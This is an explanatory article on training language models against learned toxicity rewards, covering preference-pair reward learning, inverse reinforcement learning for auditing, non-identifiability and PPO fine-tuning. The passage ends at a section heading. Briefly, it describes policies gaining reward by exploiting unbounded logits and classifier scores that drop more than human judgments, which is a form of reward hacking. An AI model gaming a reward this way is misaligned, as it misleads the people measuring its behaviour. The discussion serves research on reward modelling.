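# Learned toxicity rewards for language models, and whether their accuracy lowers output toxicity

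## What does it mean to train a language model against a learned toxicity reward?

Training a language model against a learned toxicity reward means adjusting the model until it writes text that a second model scores as harmless. The second model learned to score text from examples, most often pairs of texts with one labeled as better. The method is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of fitting a language model to people's preferences. Researchers call it RLHF even in the many experiments where a program replaces the humans.

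A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, and it generates text by drawing one token after another. The text it starts from is called the prompt, and what it adds is the continuation, or output. Language models learn these probabilities from enormous collections of web text, some of which is abusive. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran a toxicity classifier over the training text of GPT-2 (released by OpenAI in 2019), and it labelled 4.3% of the documents toxic.

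"Toxic" here means rude, hateful, threatening or obscene in wording, so a false or dangerous text can score close to zero if it is polite. In practice, a text is toxic if human raters or a classifier label it so. Most of this work inherits its definition from Perspective API, a free classifier from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. It defines a comment as toxic if it is rude or unreasonable and would probably drive others out of the conversation. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) points out that this public definition requires both the rudeness and the effect on readers, while the instructions to Jigsaw's raters require only one of the two.

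### From labels to a toxicity score

People or a classifier first label single texts as toxic or harmless, or compare two continuations of the same prompt and mark the better one, which makes a preference pair. Researchers then use these labels or pairs to fit a reward model, a function that takes a text and returns a number, higher for preferred text.

The next step is to fine-tune the language model, which is called the policy in this role. The policy writes continuations for thousands of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm raises the probability of those that scored well. Most of the experiments use proximal policy optimization (PPO) with a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving too far from the starting model. Afterwards, the researchers sample new outputs from the fine-tuned policy, and a judge, again a classifier or a person, scores them. The toxicity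 rate is the share of outputs that score above some threshold, usually 0.5.

In this example, the prompt is "My new neighbour turned out to be", and the policy has only three possible continuations, to keep the arithmetic simple. All the numbers below are invented.

| Continuation | Times in 100, before | Classifier's toxicity score | Learned reward | Times in 100, after training on the classifier | Times in 100, after training on the learned reward |
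|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a retired nurse who keeps bees" | 50 | 0.02 | 2.1 | 97 | 77 |
| "someone you hide your children from" | 20 | 0.61 | 1.7 | 2 | 21 |
| "an idiot who can't park a car" | 30 | 0.94 | −1.3 | 1 | 2 |

A researcher who wants to reward harmlessness can use the negative of the classifier's toxicity score. To make a learned reward instead, the researcher uses the classifier to rank pairs of continuations and fits a new model to the rankings. In the table, the new model orders all three pairs correctly. But it gives the sneer about children almost the same score as the continuation about bees, so replacing the sneer with the bees during fine-tuning raises the reward only slightly. The toxicity rate, measured by the classifier at a threshold of 0.5, falls from 50% to 3% after training on the classifier's score, but only to 23% after training on the learned reward.

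### Three things called "the reward"

Papers in this field use "the reward" to mean human judgement, a classifier that an experiment treats as correct, or a model trained to imitate that classifier. The difference affects how to read nearly every number that follows.

Training against a learned toxicity reward is supposed to serve human judgement, which is expensive and inconsistent. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), people chose the most positive of four continuations. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with their hired labellers 38% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

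The ground-truth reward is usually a toxicity classifier. It counts as the ground truth because the experimenter declares its scores correct and measures everything else against them. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) calls such a reward "an automated substitute for human input".

The learned reward is a reward model fitted to preference pairs to approximate the ground-truth reward. The pairs can come directly from the classifier, as in the table. Joselowitz and colleagues instead fine-tuned a policy against the classifier, paired its outputs with those of the untuned model, and labelled the fine-tuned model's text as preferred. Inferring a reward from a model's behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Its purpose here is auditing, since outsiders seldom see the reward used to train a finished model.

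Training a learned reward to imitate an existing classifier is useful because the correct reward is known. Ziegler and colleagues did this with sentiment. They trained a classifier on Amazon reviews, used it to simulate a human who always picks the more positive continuation, and tested how many such choices a learned reward needed. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, fine-tuning on the learned reward raised the classifier's score almost as much as fine-tuning on the classifier directly. Real labellers would not have allowed that comparison, because nobody can write down their preferences as a function and train on it.

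The other reason is cost. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model instead of people because the human data needed for careful measurement would have cost too much. A sentiment experiment in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) generated four continuations for each of 25,000 film review openings and used a classifier to rank every possible pair among the four, producing 150,000 preference pairs without human labels.

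A model can score well on a learned reward and still write text that people like less. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a policy on 5,000 real human comparisons, and human judges preferred its continuations to those of the policy trained on the review classifier by 77% to 23%. Toxicity classifiers have a similar weakness, in that they agree with people less often on text that models write. *RealToxicityPrompts* reports that three of its authors labelled 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs by hand, and agreed with Perspective on 88% of the documents and 80% of the outputs. Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) found in *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* that their own toxicity classifier agreed with human labels on 94% of existing comments and 87% of generated sentences. The samples are small, but the lower figures are the relevant ones because fine-tuning uses the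 classifier only on generated text.

### RealToxicityPrompts and the Jigsaw comments

RealToxicityPrompts, one of two commonly used sources of text, supplies openings for a model to continue. Gehman and colleagues took sentences from a large collection of English web pages and scored them with Perspective. Because toxic sentences are rare online, they drew 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's 0-to-1 scale, then cut each sentence in half to make a prompt and its original continuation. This produced 99,016 prompts, averaging about 12 tokens, of which 21,744 scored as toxic. Toxicity was mostly confined to one half of a sentence. The harmless-looking prompts are often more interesting because their original continuations may be toxic.

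The scores in the dataset are out of date. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same sentences with Perspective in February 2023, after Jigsaw had retrained it, and the number of toxic prompts dropped to 11,676. An experiment that selects "toxic prompts" by the published scores therefore uses a different set from one that rescores them first. Rescoring will be impossible after December 31, 2026, when the service stops, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. To keep a fixed record, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

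The Jigsaw comments are finished texts with human labels, which makes them useful for training a classifier or testing a reward. "Jigsaw" can refer to two collections. The older one consists of comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors argue about articles. TensorFlow's catalogue lists its labels, which cover toxicity in general and subtypes such as threats, insults, obscenity and identity attacks. The newer collection has close to two million reader comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. Sketch Engine's *Toxicity Corpus* explains that each label in this collection is the fraction of raters who found the comment toxic. A label of 0.5 means the raters split evenly, and a researcher who uses that value as a cutoff between toxic and non-toxic comments loses the information about how much raters disagreed.

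Experiments often use only a small part of this data. Joselowitz and colleagues used 1,000 toxic and 1,000 non-toxic sentences and kept 500 of them for testing. The two sources are also less independent than they seem. Jigsaw built the classifier behind the RealToxicityPrompts scores and ran the labelling of the comments, so a reward that does well on both matches only one organisation's idea of toxicity.

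### Early history, 2019 to 2022

Later experiments take their set-up from a 2020 study of models that are now long out of date. Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations per prompt from five language models. Given a non-toxic prompt, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation 48% of the time, and GPT-3, a far larger model, did so 50% of the time. The team then tried the methods available at the time on GPT-2. Banning a list of swearwords and slurs reduced the 48% only to 43%, because a model can write toxic text without those words. Further training on non-toxic web text reduced it to 23%. Using a classifier to steer the model as it wrote reduced it to 17%, but took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for unmodified GPT-2.

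By then, the alternative of using a classifier's verdict as a training signal already existed. Ziegler and colleagues had done it for sentiment in 2019. In January 2020, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a small GPT-2 with a classifier that recognised breaches of social norms. The classifier was trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic in which one boy always misbehaves and the other never does. They showed that the same procedure worked with a toxicity classifier.

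Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, used PPO with prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and a reward model trained on about 1.8 million Jigsaw comments, a combination that later work kept. They designed the reward model to reduce a bias in toxicity classifiers, which wrongly flag text as toxic when it merely mentions a group that often suffers abuse. A policy trained on such a classifier will learn to avoid mentioning the group.

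The same year, *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used Perspective itself, instead of a learned reward, both to train GPT-2-large and to judge the result. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 52% to 4.4% with PPO, and to 3.5% with the paper's own algorithm, also called Quark. Fine-tuning can therefore greatly reduce the score it targets. People who compared Quark's outputs with the original GPT-2's also saw an improvement, but a much smaller one. They called Quark's less toxic in 21% of cases and GPT-2's in 7%, and chose neither in the rest.

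### Does a more accurate reward give a less toxic model?

Researchers usually check a learned reward by its accuracy, meaning how often its label for a text, or its ranking of a pair of texts, matches the ground truth. Measuring accuracy takes little compute and requires no fine-tuning. But developers want a model that writes less toxic text, and a reward that classifies toxicity more accurately may or may not produce a less toxic model.

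*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a more accurate learned reward does lower output toxicity. It compares a standard IRL reward with one that concentrates on the pairs it gets wrong or nearly wrong. The second was 5.4 percentage points more accurate on a set of 10,000 Jigsaw comments. Fine-tuning with the standard reward left a toxicity rate of about 9%, compared with about 6% for the second reward and about 4% for the ground-truth classifier. Toxicity was therefore lower with the more accurate reward, as one would hope, but the accuracy comparison used rewards learned from the text of one small model, Pythia-410M, while the toxicity rates come from another, SmolLM2-360M.

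Joselowitz and colleagues obtained a less clear-cut result. On their larger model, also a Pythia with 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the learned reward labelled 88.5% of the test sentences correctly, slightly more than the classifier it was imitating. The policy trained on the learned reward had a toxicity probability of 22.3% on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 22.2% for the policy trained on the classifier and 23.7% before training on either. The gap between the two trained policies is well within the variation between runs, so the learned reward's extra accuracy did not measurably lower toxicity.

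Both experiments used models with fewer than half a billion parameters. Almost all the direct evidence on this question comes from models with no more than about 3 billion, a small fraction of the size of the assistants people use in 2026.

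## How is a toxicity reward learned from preference pairs?

A preference pair records which of two texts was preferred, but gives neither a score. Researchers need an assumption about how scores lead to choices before they can use thousands of these pairs to learn a function that scores any text. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, introduced in 1952, which is also a standard way to rank sports teams from match results.

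### From one choice to a loss

Under the Bradley-Terry model every text has a reward, and the probability that a rater prefers text A to text B depends only on the difference d between their rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = reward of A − reward of B

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. It gives 0.5 when the rewards are equal and approaches 1 as A's reward rises further above B's. If A's reward is 1.2 higher than B's, exp(−1.2) is about 0.30 and 1/1.30 is about 0.77, so the model predicts that about 77 raters in 100 will choose A.

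*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions this requires. Each text has a fixed true value for its prompt. Each rater adds a personal bias to each text's value and picks the text with the higher total. The difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. If it instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a reward difference of 1.2 would mean a 0.88 probability that the rater picks the text with the higher reward. The logistic version is popular partly because it is mathematically convenient.

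Fitting the reward means finding the one that makes the observed choices as probable as possible. Multiplying thousands of probabilities gives a vanishingly small number, so in practice one adds up their logarithms and flips the sign. The loss for a single pair is then

loss = −ln P(observed choice) = ln(1 + exp(−d)),

where d is now the reward of the preferred text minus that of the rejected one. In the example the loss is 0.26 if the rater chose A and 1.46 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the reward to bring down the average loss, and misranked pairs have more influence on it. The slope of the loss is 0.23 for a pair that the reward ranks correctly by 1.2, and 0.77 for a pair that it ranks wrongly by the same amount. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, sums the procedure up as logistic regression on reward differences.

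Disagreement among raters determines the size of the gap between two rewards. If 100 people compare A with B and 77 choose A, the average loss is lowest when the rewards differ by about 1.2, because a larger gap would raise the loss on the 23 who chose B by more than it lowered the loss on the other 77. If a classifier ranks the pairs instead, its choices are always consistent, so as long as the reward can reproduce its ranking, widening every gap always lowers the loss a little more. The final spacing then depends on the features, any penalty for large weights and when the researcher stops training. This is one way a learned reward can get the order right and the spacing wrong, as it did in the invented example about the new neighbour.

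Sun and colleagues argue that a reward only has to put texts in the right order, since it is used to identify the good response. That is correct for a program that generates several responses and keeps the best one. But fine-tuning weights every output by its reward, so the spacing between rewards also matters, which is why so many of the sneers in that example remained.

### Where the pairs come from

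When people choose between two outputs, the one they reject can come from a source other than the policy being trained. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists earlier checkpoints, deliberately adversarial generators and human writers.

The toxicity experiments mostly use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. This needs no raters because the detoxified model's output always counts as preferred to the base model's. The idea is much older than language models. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms for choosing among them.

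In these pairs, "preferred" means only that the text came from the detoxified model. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect this to be enough to recover the training reward. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty has a known ideal solution, in which the tuned model's probability for an output is the base model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Outputs that became more likely are therefore the ones with high rewards, and a function that is as good as possible at telling which model wrote a text has recovered the training reward, apart from its scale and a constant for each prompt. Real fine-tuning doesn't fully reach this solution, and if the tuned model also picked up a habit of writing shorter sentences, the learned reward will favour short sentences too.

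A pair's label can be wrong, because both models sample their outputs at random and the detoxified model sometimes writes the more toxic text. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, accept this and treat the detoxified model as a noisy rater. The Bradley-Terry loss can tolerate a few wrong labels, much as it tolerates a minority of human raters who disagree with the rest.

Some labels also carry no information about toxicity, because neither output in the pair is toxic and the preference rests on something else. Most pairs are probably like this unless researchers filter them. Before any detoxification, the models that Bou and colleagues studied wrote toxic continuations for only about 12% to 26% of a fixed set of high-risk prompts.

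A reward learned from pairs with almost no contrast can fail to detect toxicity. In one set of runs by Joselowitz and colleagues, the first round of fine-tuning had failed, and most outputs had the same toxicity score before and after it. The reward they learned from the 70-million-parameter model in this set gave toxic and harmless test sentences average scores of about 406 and 407, and flagged none of the toxic ones.

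### Margin and maximum-entropy losses

IRL has an awkward trivial answer. If every text has a reward of zero, then no behaviour is better than any other, and the zero reward "explains" whatever the model does. A margin loss excludes this answer by requiring the preferred text to win by at least some amount M:

margin loss = M − d if d is below M, and 0 otherwise

In maximum-margin inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a pair with a margin of 0.8 and a reward difference of 0.3 has a loss of 0.5. Once the difference reaches 0.8, the loss is zero and the pair no longer influences the learned reward.

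Maximum-entropy IRL instead picks, among the rewards that fit the demonstrations, the one that adds the fewest assumptions. With only two outputs to compare, its loss is ln(1 + exp(−d/τ)), where d is the difference between their rewards and the temperature τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to small differences. At a temperature of 1, this is exactly the Bradley-Terry loss, and a difference of 0.3 gives a loss of about 0.55. As d grows, the pair has less influence on the learned reward, but its influence never reaches zero.

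Joselowitz and colleagues use a third loss, which is −d when d is positive and −2d when d is negative. They added the factor of 2 to make the reward especially sensitive to toxic text that outscores harmless text.

| Reward difference d | Margin loss (M = 0.8) | Maximum-entropy loss (τ = 1) | Asymmetric loss, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1.80 | 1.31 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.3 |
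| 0.8 | 0 | 0.37 | −0.8 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0.05 | −3.0 |

The loss in the last column has no lower bound, because the printed formula places no upper limit on the gap it rewards. A difference of 300 counts as a hundred times better than a difference of 3, and once a reward's total loss is negative, doubling all its weights always lowers the loss further. Other parts of the paper do include limits. Its training details mention a minimum margin and a penalty factor, both set to 5 for the smaller model and 10 for the larger one, while its pseudocode restricts the weights to a total length of 1. The formula, training details and pseudocode cannot all describe the same computation, so the released code is a better guide than the equation for reproducing the result.

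### A small head on frozen features

In a chess or football league, each competitor plays many times, so a statistician can estimate a separate strength for each. Sun and colleagues give the example of a chatbot ranking in which 130 models were compared 1.7 million times, more than 26,000 comparisons per model. A text in a preference dataset usually appears in only one comparison, which is too little to estimate its score separately. Such a score would also be useless, since the reward has to score texts that nobody has written yet.

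The solution is to describe each text by a list of numbers, called features, and to learn how much each number counts. A language model already computes such a list when it processes a text. Researchers can freeze the model, leaving its parameters unchanged, and train only a small "head" that converts the features into a reward. In the simplest case, the head multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Training this head with the Bradley-Terry loss is logistic regression on the difference between the two texts' features.

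The experiments use different features. Joselowitz and colleagues put one linear layer on the base model's internal representation. Bou and colleagues also use a linear layer, but average the model's internal states over all the output tokens. Patel and colleagues, in their failure-aware method, take features from a separate small model that turns sentences into vectors, and add a two-layer network. Unlike the others, Beigi and colleagues use a large reward network, with 98 million parameters.

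Small heads need little compute and few examples, but they can only use distinctions that the features contain. If a polite insult and a compliment look nearly the same in the features, no weights will separate them. The features seem to improve with the size of the frozen model. When Bou and colleagues moved from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.1-8B, the share of pairs that the learned reward ranked correctly rose only from 75% to 77%, but its F1 score on single texts (a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1) rose from 0.75 to 0.85.

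### Learning a single reward

The procedure of Joselowitz and colleagues is the simplest of those in this field:

1. Collect pairs of outputs from the original Pythia model and its detoxified version.
2. Freeze the original model and attach a linear layer that turns its representation of a text into a reward.
3. Draw 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences from a pool of 1,500, score them all, and compute the asymmetric loss on the differences.
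4. Adjust the linear layer to lower the loss, then go back to step 3, for up to 60 passes.

The paper's pseudocode gives a more classical version. It averages the features of the tuned model's outputs, then searches for the weights that best separate this average from the average of every competing policy so far. It uses those weights to generate a new competing policy and repeats the search until the remaining gap is small enough. In both versions, the reward increases along the directions in which the tuned model differs from others.

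On held-out sentences, the 70-million-parameter model's reward was about 10 points higher for harmless text than for toxic text on average. For the 410-million-parameter model, the gap was almost 26 points. The raw sizes mean little by themselves, given the uncertainty about the margin, and they also varied from pass to pass. Joselowitz and colleagues kept the reward from each of the 60 passes on the smaller model. Eight of these rewards had F1 scores above 0.80 but still differed in how much they rewarded harmless text and punished toxic text.

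### Many rewards fit the same pairs

This disagreement is an example of non-identifiability. Suppose a reward subtracts *a* points for each swearword in a text and *b* points for each insult aimed at a person, and uses no other features. If the rejected text in every training pair contains one swearword and one insult, and the preferred text contains neither, the reward difference is always *a* + *b*.

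Weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all give a difference of 2 on every pair, so each of the three losses above is the same for all of them. More pairs of the same kind would not distinguish them. If the test pairs resemble the training pairs, all three rewards also have perfect accuracy. But the first reward does not penalize "someone you hide your children from", which insults without swearing, so it gives a policy no training signal against polite insults. The third does not penalize friendly swearing, however much there is.

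Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out, for several kinds of data, which rewards cannot be told apart even with unlimited data. By their condition, the ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. For example, adding 5 points to the reward for every output for one prompt is harmless. The addition cancels out in every comparison between two outputs for that prompt, so preferences cannot reveal it, and it does not change which outputs fine-tuning should favour. The ambiguity in the two-feature example is not harmless, because its three rewards would produce different policies.

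The danger for an auditor is inputs that the preference pairs did not cover. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) warns that two rewards can lead to the same outputs during training but very different behaviour once the inputs change. It suggests reporting a distribution over the plausible rewards instead of picking one.

Joselowitz and colleagues call non-identifiability a strength, arguing that human preferences vary and a practitioner can choose the reward that suits the task. This argument is reasonable for training a new model but much less convincing for the paper's other aim, finding out what an existing model was trained to do. An auditor choosing among equally good rewards would be relying on their own preferences and would learn nothing about the model from that choice.

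### Stricter requirements for misranked pairs

One response to the problem is to focus more on the pairs that separate the candidate rewards. In the example, a single comparison between a polite insult and a harmless sentence would eliminate the (2, 0) reward, because it scores both texts the same and the comparison requires a gap between them. Patel and colleagues built their failure-aware method on this observation. They call a pair a failure if the current reward ranks the two texts wrongly or scores them almost the same.

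The method first fits a reward with either the margin loss or the maximum-entropy loss. It then collects the pairs on which the reward fails, adds a second head to the reward network for them, and fits again with a stricter loss. Under the margin loss, a failed pair has to clear a larger margin than an ordinary pair. Under the maximum-entropy loss, it gets more weight or a lower temperature. The extra penalty starts at a factor of 10 and decays during training. Researchers can identify failures with the ground-truth classifier, or they can use the pairs on which the reward's own scores are least decisive. The version without the classifier runs for 100 rounds, and the share of pairs treated as failures falls from 20% to zero.

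The paper proves that these stricter terms shrink the feasible set, the set of rewards that satisfy all the requirements. For the margin loss, any reward that meets the larger margin on a pair also meets the smaller one, so tightening a requirement can remove rewards from the set but never add any. The paper concludes from this that the method reduces non-identifiability.

A smaller set of candidate rewards is not necessarily closer to the true reward. Take the two features again, and suppose the true reward subtracts 2 points for an insult and 1 for a swearword. By chance, one training pair has the polite insult as its preferred text and a friendly sentence with a swearword as the rejected one. The true reward scores the rejected text 1 point higher, so it counts as wrong on this pair. A method that looks for failures will pick out such pairs and tighten their constraints. This shrinks the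 set but moves it away from the true reward, because the remaining candidates punish swearwords more and insults less.

The proof for the maximum-entropy loss shows less than it seems to. It shows that giving failures more weight raises the total loss, so fewer rewards stay below a fixed limit. But doubling the weight of every pair, easy or hard, would also leave fewer rewards below the limit, without changing which reward fits best. The proof for the lower-temperature variant is wrong because it assumes that lowering the temperature always raises the loss, which is true only for misranked pairs. If the reward ranks a near-tie correctly by 0.3, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the loss from 0.55 to 0.44, so the set of rewards below the limit can grow.

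The experiment in the same paper supports this concern. Patel and colleagues measured how far each learned reward was from the classifier's scores using STARC, a distance that ignores differences in scale and offset. The standard maximum-entropy reward had a distance of 0.71 and an F1 score of 0.76. When the classifier was used to identify the failures, the distance fell to 0.63 and the F1 score stayed the same. When the method identified failures without the classifier, the F1 score rose to 0.80, but the distance also rose, to 0.82. (The paper's text says this last version had the lowest distance, but its table shows the highest.) The reward with the highest F1 score was therefore also the furthest from the classifier's scores, and it was the only one that an outside auditor without access to the ground truth could have used.

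### Learning a distribution over rewards

The other response is to stop looking for a single answer. *The Alignment Auditor* uses Bayesian inference, which starts from a spread of possible rewards and narrows it as evidence comes in:

1. Compute the features of every output with the frozen language model, and put them all on a common scale.
2. Begin with a bell curve centred on zero for every weight in the linear head. This is the prior, and it expresses no opinion about which features matter.
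3. Split the preference pairs into five equal rounds.
4. Combine the prior with the Bradley-Terry probabilities of the first round's pairs to get the posterior, an updated distribution in which rewards that explain the pairs well are more probable.
5. Use this posterior as the prior for the second round, and continue in the same way through the fifth.
6. Take the average weights of the final posterior as the reward for fine-tuning.

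Step 4 has no exact formula, so Bou and colleagues approximate the posterior with a separate bell curve for each weight, adjusting the centres and widths over 3,000 small updates per round. They summarise the remaining ambiguity as the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix, which falls as the distribution occupies less volume.

On Llama-3.2-1B, this number was −196 after one round and −897 after all five, while the share of correctly ranked pairs hardly changed, from 76% to 75%. The authors conclude that the sequence of rounds removes ambiguity that accuracy cannot reveal. Fine-tuning also went badly with the reward from the first round but not with those from later rounds, so the rounds differ in at least one practical respect.

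The volume figure calls for caution, first because it adds up the change over every weight. Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 internal features, and if the head has one weight for each, the fall from −196 to −897 means that the typical uncertainty about a weight shrank by about 16%. A second reason is that exact Bayesian inference gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in five batches or all at once. If both runs saw the same pairs, the additional narrowing must come from the approximation or the longer optimisation rather than from more evidence.

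The approximation understates uncertainty where non-identifiability occurs. In the two-feature example, the pairs determine the sum *a* + *b* but not how it is split between *a* and *b*. Suppose the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 1 and the pairs fix the sum to within about 0.2. The true standard deviation of each weight is then still 0.71, but the closest approximation with two independent bell curves gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.2, as though the pairs had also determined the split. The volume can therefore shrink while the ambiguity remains. The method also allows an approximation that tracks how the weights vary together, although this takes more computation when there are thousands of them.

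### Choosing better comparisons

A third option is to learn more from each prompt by comparing more than two outputs. Beigi and colleagues compare one output of the tuned model with four outputs of the base model and train the reward to pick out the tuned one. The probability of a correct pick is exp(reward) for the tuned output divided by the sum of exp(reward) over all five outputs. If the tuned output scores 1.2 and the other four score 0, the probability is 3.32/7.32, or about 0.45, compared with 0.20 for a random guess. With one base output instead of four, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model and gives 0.77.

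They also prove that this method determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt, a harmless ambiguity. The proof assumes that the reward matches the right probabilities on every possible set of outputs. The two-feature problem would remain in a finite sample where insults and swearwords always appear together.

The additional base outputs help a little. These experiments used Llama-2-7B and rewards for general qualities such as helpfulness, so they did not test toxicity directly. Given 50,000 prompts, the learned reward agreed with the ground truth on 85.2% of pairs with one base output per prompt, 87.8% with four and 88.2% with sixteen. Training took almost four times as long with four as with one, and fourteen times as long with sixteen. The number of prompts made a larger difference, as agreement was only 80.2% with 5,000 prompts.

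For toxicity, the content of the pairs may matter more than their number. Patel and colleagues kept the number of pairs fixed and varied the share of informative pairs, in which the rejected text was toxic and the preferred text was not. Most of the remaining pairs had two harmless texts. As the share of informative pairs rose, the learned rewards came closer to the ground truth with every method. The failure-aware method improved the most, but when informative pairs were very scarce it did no better than the standard methods and sometimes slightly worse. A likely reason is that two harmless texts should be nearly tied, so a method that treats near-ties as failures will focus on pairs that contain no information about toxicity.

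Joselowitz and colleagues saw something similar in a toy experiment with sentences of the form "The [entity] is [adjective]". Adding toxic examples to a fixed set of harmless ones raised the learned reward's precision from 64% to a peak of 74%. When they kept the toxic examples fixed and added harmless ones, both precision and ranking quality fell.

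## How does the reward change what the model writes?

A reward model only scores text. Fine-tuning has to turn those scores into new probabilities for the language model, and the same reward can leave very different amounts of toxic text depending on how this is done. Most methods start from the same objective:

objective = average reward − β × KL

The average is over the policy's own outputs. KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average of ln(policy's probability for an output / starting model's probability for it). β is again the strength of the penalty, which discourages the policy from giving up fluent text for a higher score.

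### One round of PPO

PPO raises this objective in rounds, each with the same steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts, often 256.
2. Have the policy write a continuation for each, usually 20 to 30 tokens long.
3. Score each continuation with the reward model and subtract the KL penalty.
4. Subtract the expected score for that prompt, which a second network, the value model, learns to predict. The difference is called the advantage.
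5. In several small updates, make continuations with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
6. Discard the continuations and start again with the updated policy.

In a simpler version of the new neighbour example, with new invented numbers, the prompt has only two possible continuations. The policy writes the one about bees 60% of the time, for a reward of 1, and the insult about parking 40% of the time, for a reward of −1. The expected reward is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. Subtracting this from each reward gives the bee continuation an advantage of 0.8 and the insult an advantage of −1.2, so the update moves probability from the insult to the bee continuation. If both continuations had the same reward, both advantages would be zero and the policy would not change, however high the reward.

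PPO also limits how much one round can change the model. It computes the ratio of each output's new probability to its probability at the start of the round, and ignores any gain from pushing this ratio beyond a set range, usually 0.8 to 1.2. Samples of the insult stop affecting the update once its probability has fallen from 40% to 32%, and samples of the bees stop once theirs has risen from 60% to 72%. In practice, implementations apply the limit to each token separately. They also spread the KL penalty over the tokens, while the reward model's score normally arrives only at the last one, as Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*.

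The KL penalty is zero at the start of the first round because the policy and the starting model are still identical. Suppose the round ends with the bees at 70% and the insult at 30%, and β is 1. The penalty now subtracts ln(0.7/0.6), or 0.15, from the bees' reward and adds 0.29 to the insult's, because the insult has become rarer than in the starting model. The two rewards are then 0.85 and −0.71, closer together than before. They become equal, at about 0.58, when the bees reach 92%, and further updates then leave the policy unchanged.

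A smaller β moves this end point further from the starting model. The table gives the insult's final share for a reward gap of 2, as in the example, and for a gap of 0.4, the difference between the learned reward's scores for the bees and the sneer about children in the first example.

| β | Insult's share, reward gap of 2 | Insult's share, reward gap of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 38% |
| 1 | 8% | 31% |
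| 0.5 | 1% | 23% |
| 0.2 | under 0.01% | 8% |

With the narrower gap, β has to be five times smaller to remove as many insults. Only the gap divided by β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Two learned rewards that rank every pair identically can therefore produce different toxicity rates because one has a larger scale. An experiment that compares rewards has to put them on a common scale or tune β separately for each.

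### The Hugging Face recipe

Many detoxification experiments copy their settings from one worked example, which Hugging Face published in 2023 in the documentation for TRL, its library for reinforcement learning on language models. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) followed this example in *A Snapshot of Influence*, using GPT-Neo, an open model from 2021 with 2.7 billion parameters. They used the first 10 to 15 tokens of texts in RealToxicityPrompts as prompts, had the model write 30 more tokens, and scored the result with Facebook's hate speech classifier. One pass through the prompts took 109 batches of 256 continuations, and they trained on each batch four times with PPO.

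The reward is the classifier's raw logit for "not hate", the unbounded number it computes before converting its output to a probability. In a simple classifier with one logit, raising the logit from 3 to 6 raises the probability only from 95.3% to 99.8%, but it adds 3 points of reward. The policy therefore still gains a lot by making harmless text look even more harmless. Hate speech is also a narrower category than toxicity, because it means abuse aimed at a group. The insult about parking is rude, but a good hate-speech classifier could reasonably label it "not hate".

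A separate classifier scores the finished model's output, so that the evaluation does not repeat the reward. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, the test prompts were 400 complete toxic comments from Wikipedia, which are longer than the training prompts and more likely to lead to a toxic reply. The classifier is an odd choice, because it was built to detect hate speech in Danish and these experiments apply it to English text.

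Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same recipe in *Dr. Post-Training* and reported more of its settings. They kept the 35,109 prompts with a published toxicity score above 0.3, trained on 80% of them, and started β at 0.02. An adaptive rule then raises β if the policy moves further from the starting model than a set target, and lowers it if the policy stays closer.

At a β of 0.02, a logit gap of 3 would multiply the odds between two continuations by exp(150) in the ideal solution. The ideal policy would almost always write the highest-scoring continuation for each prompt. About 110 rounds of training leave the policy far from that ideal, so the final toxicity depends heavily on how far the policy gets before training stops. The training method could therefore make a large difference even when the reward is fixed.

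### Rewarding each sentence

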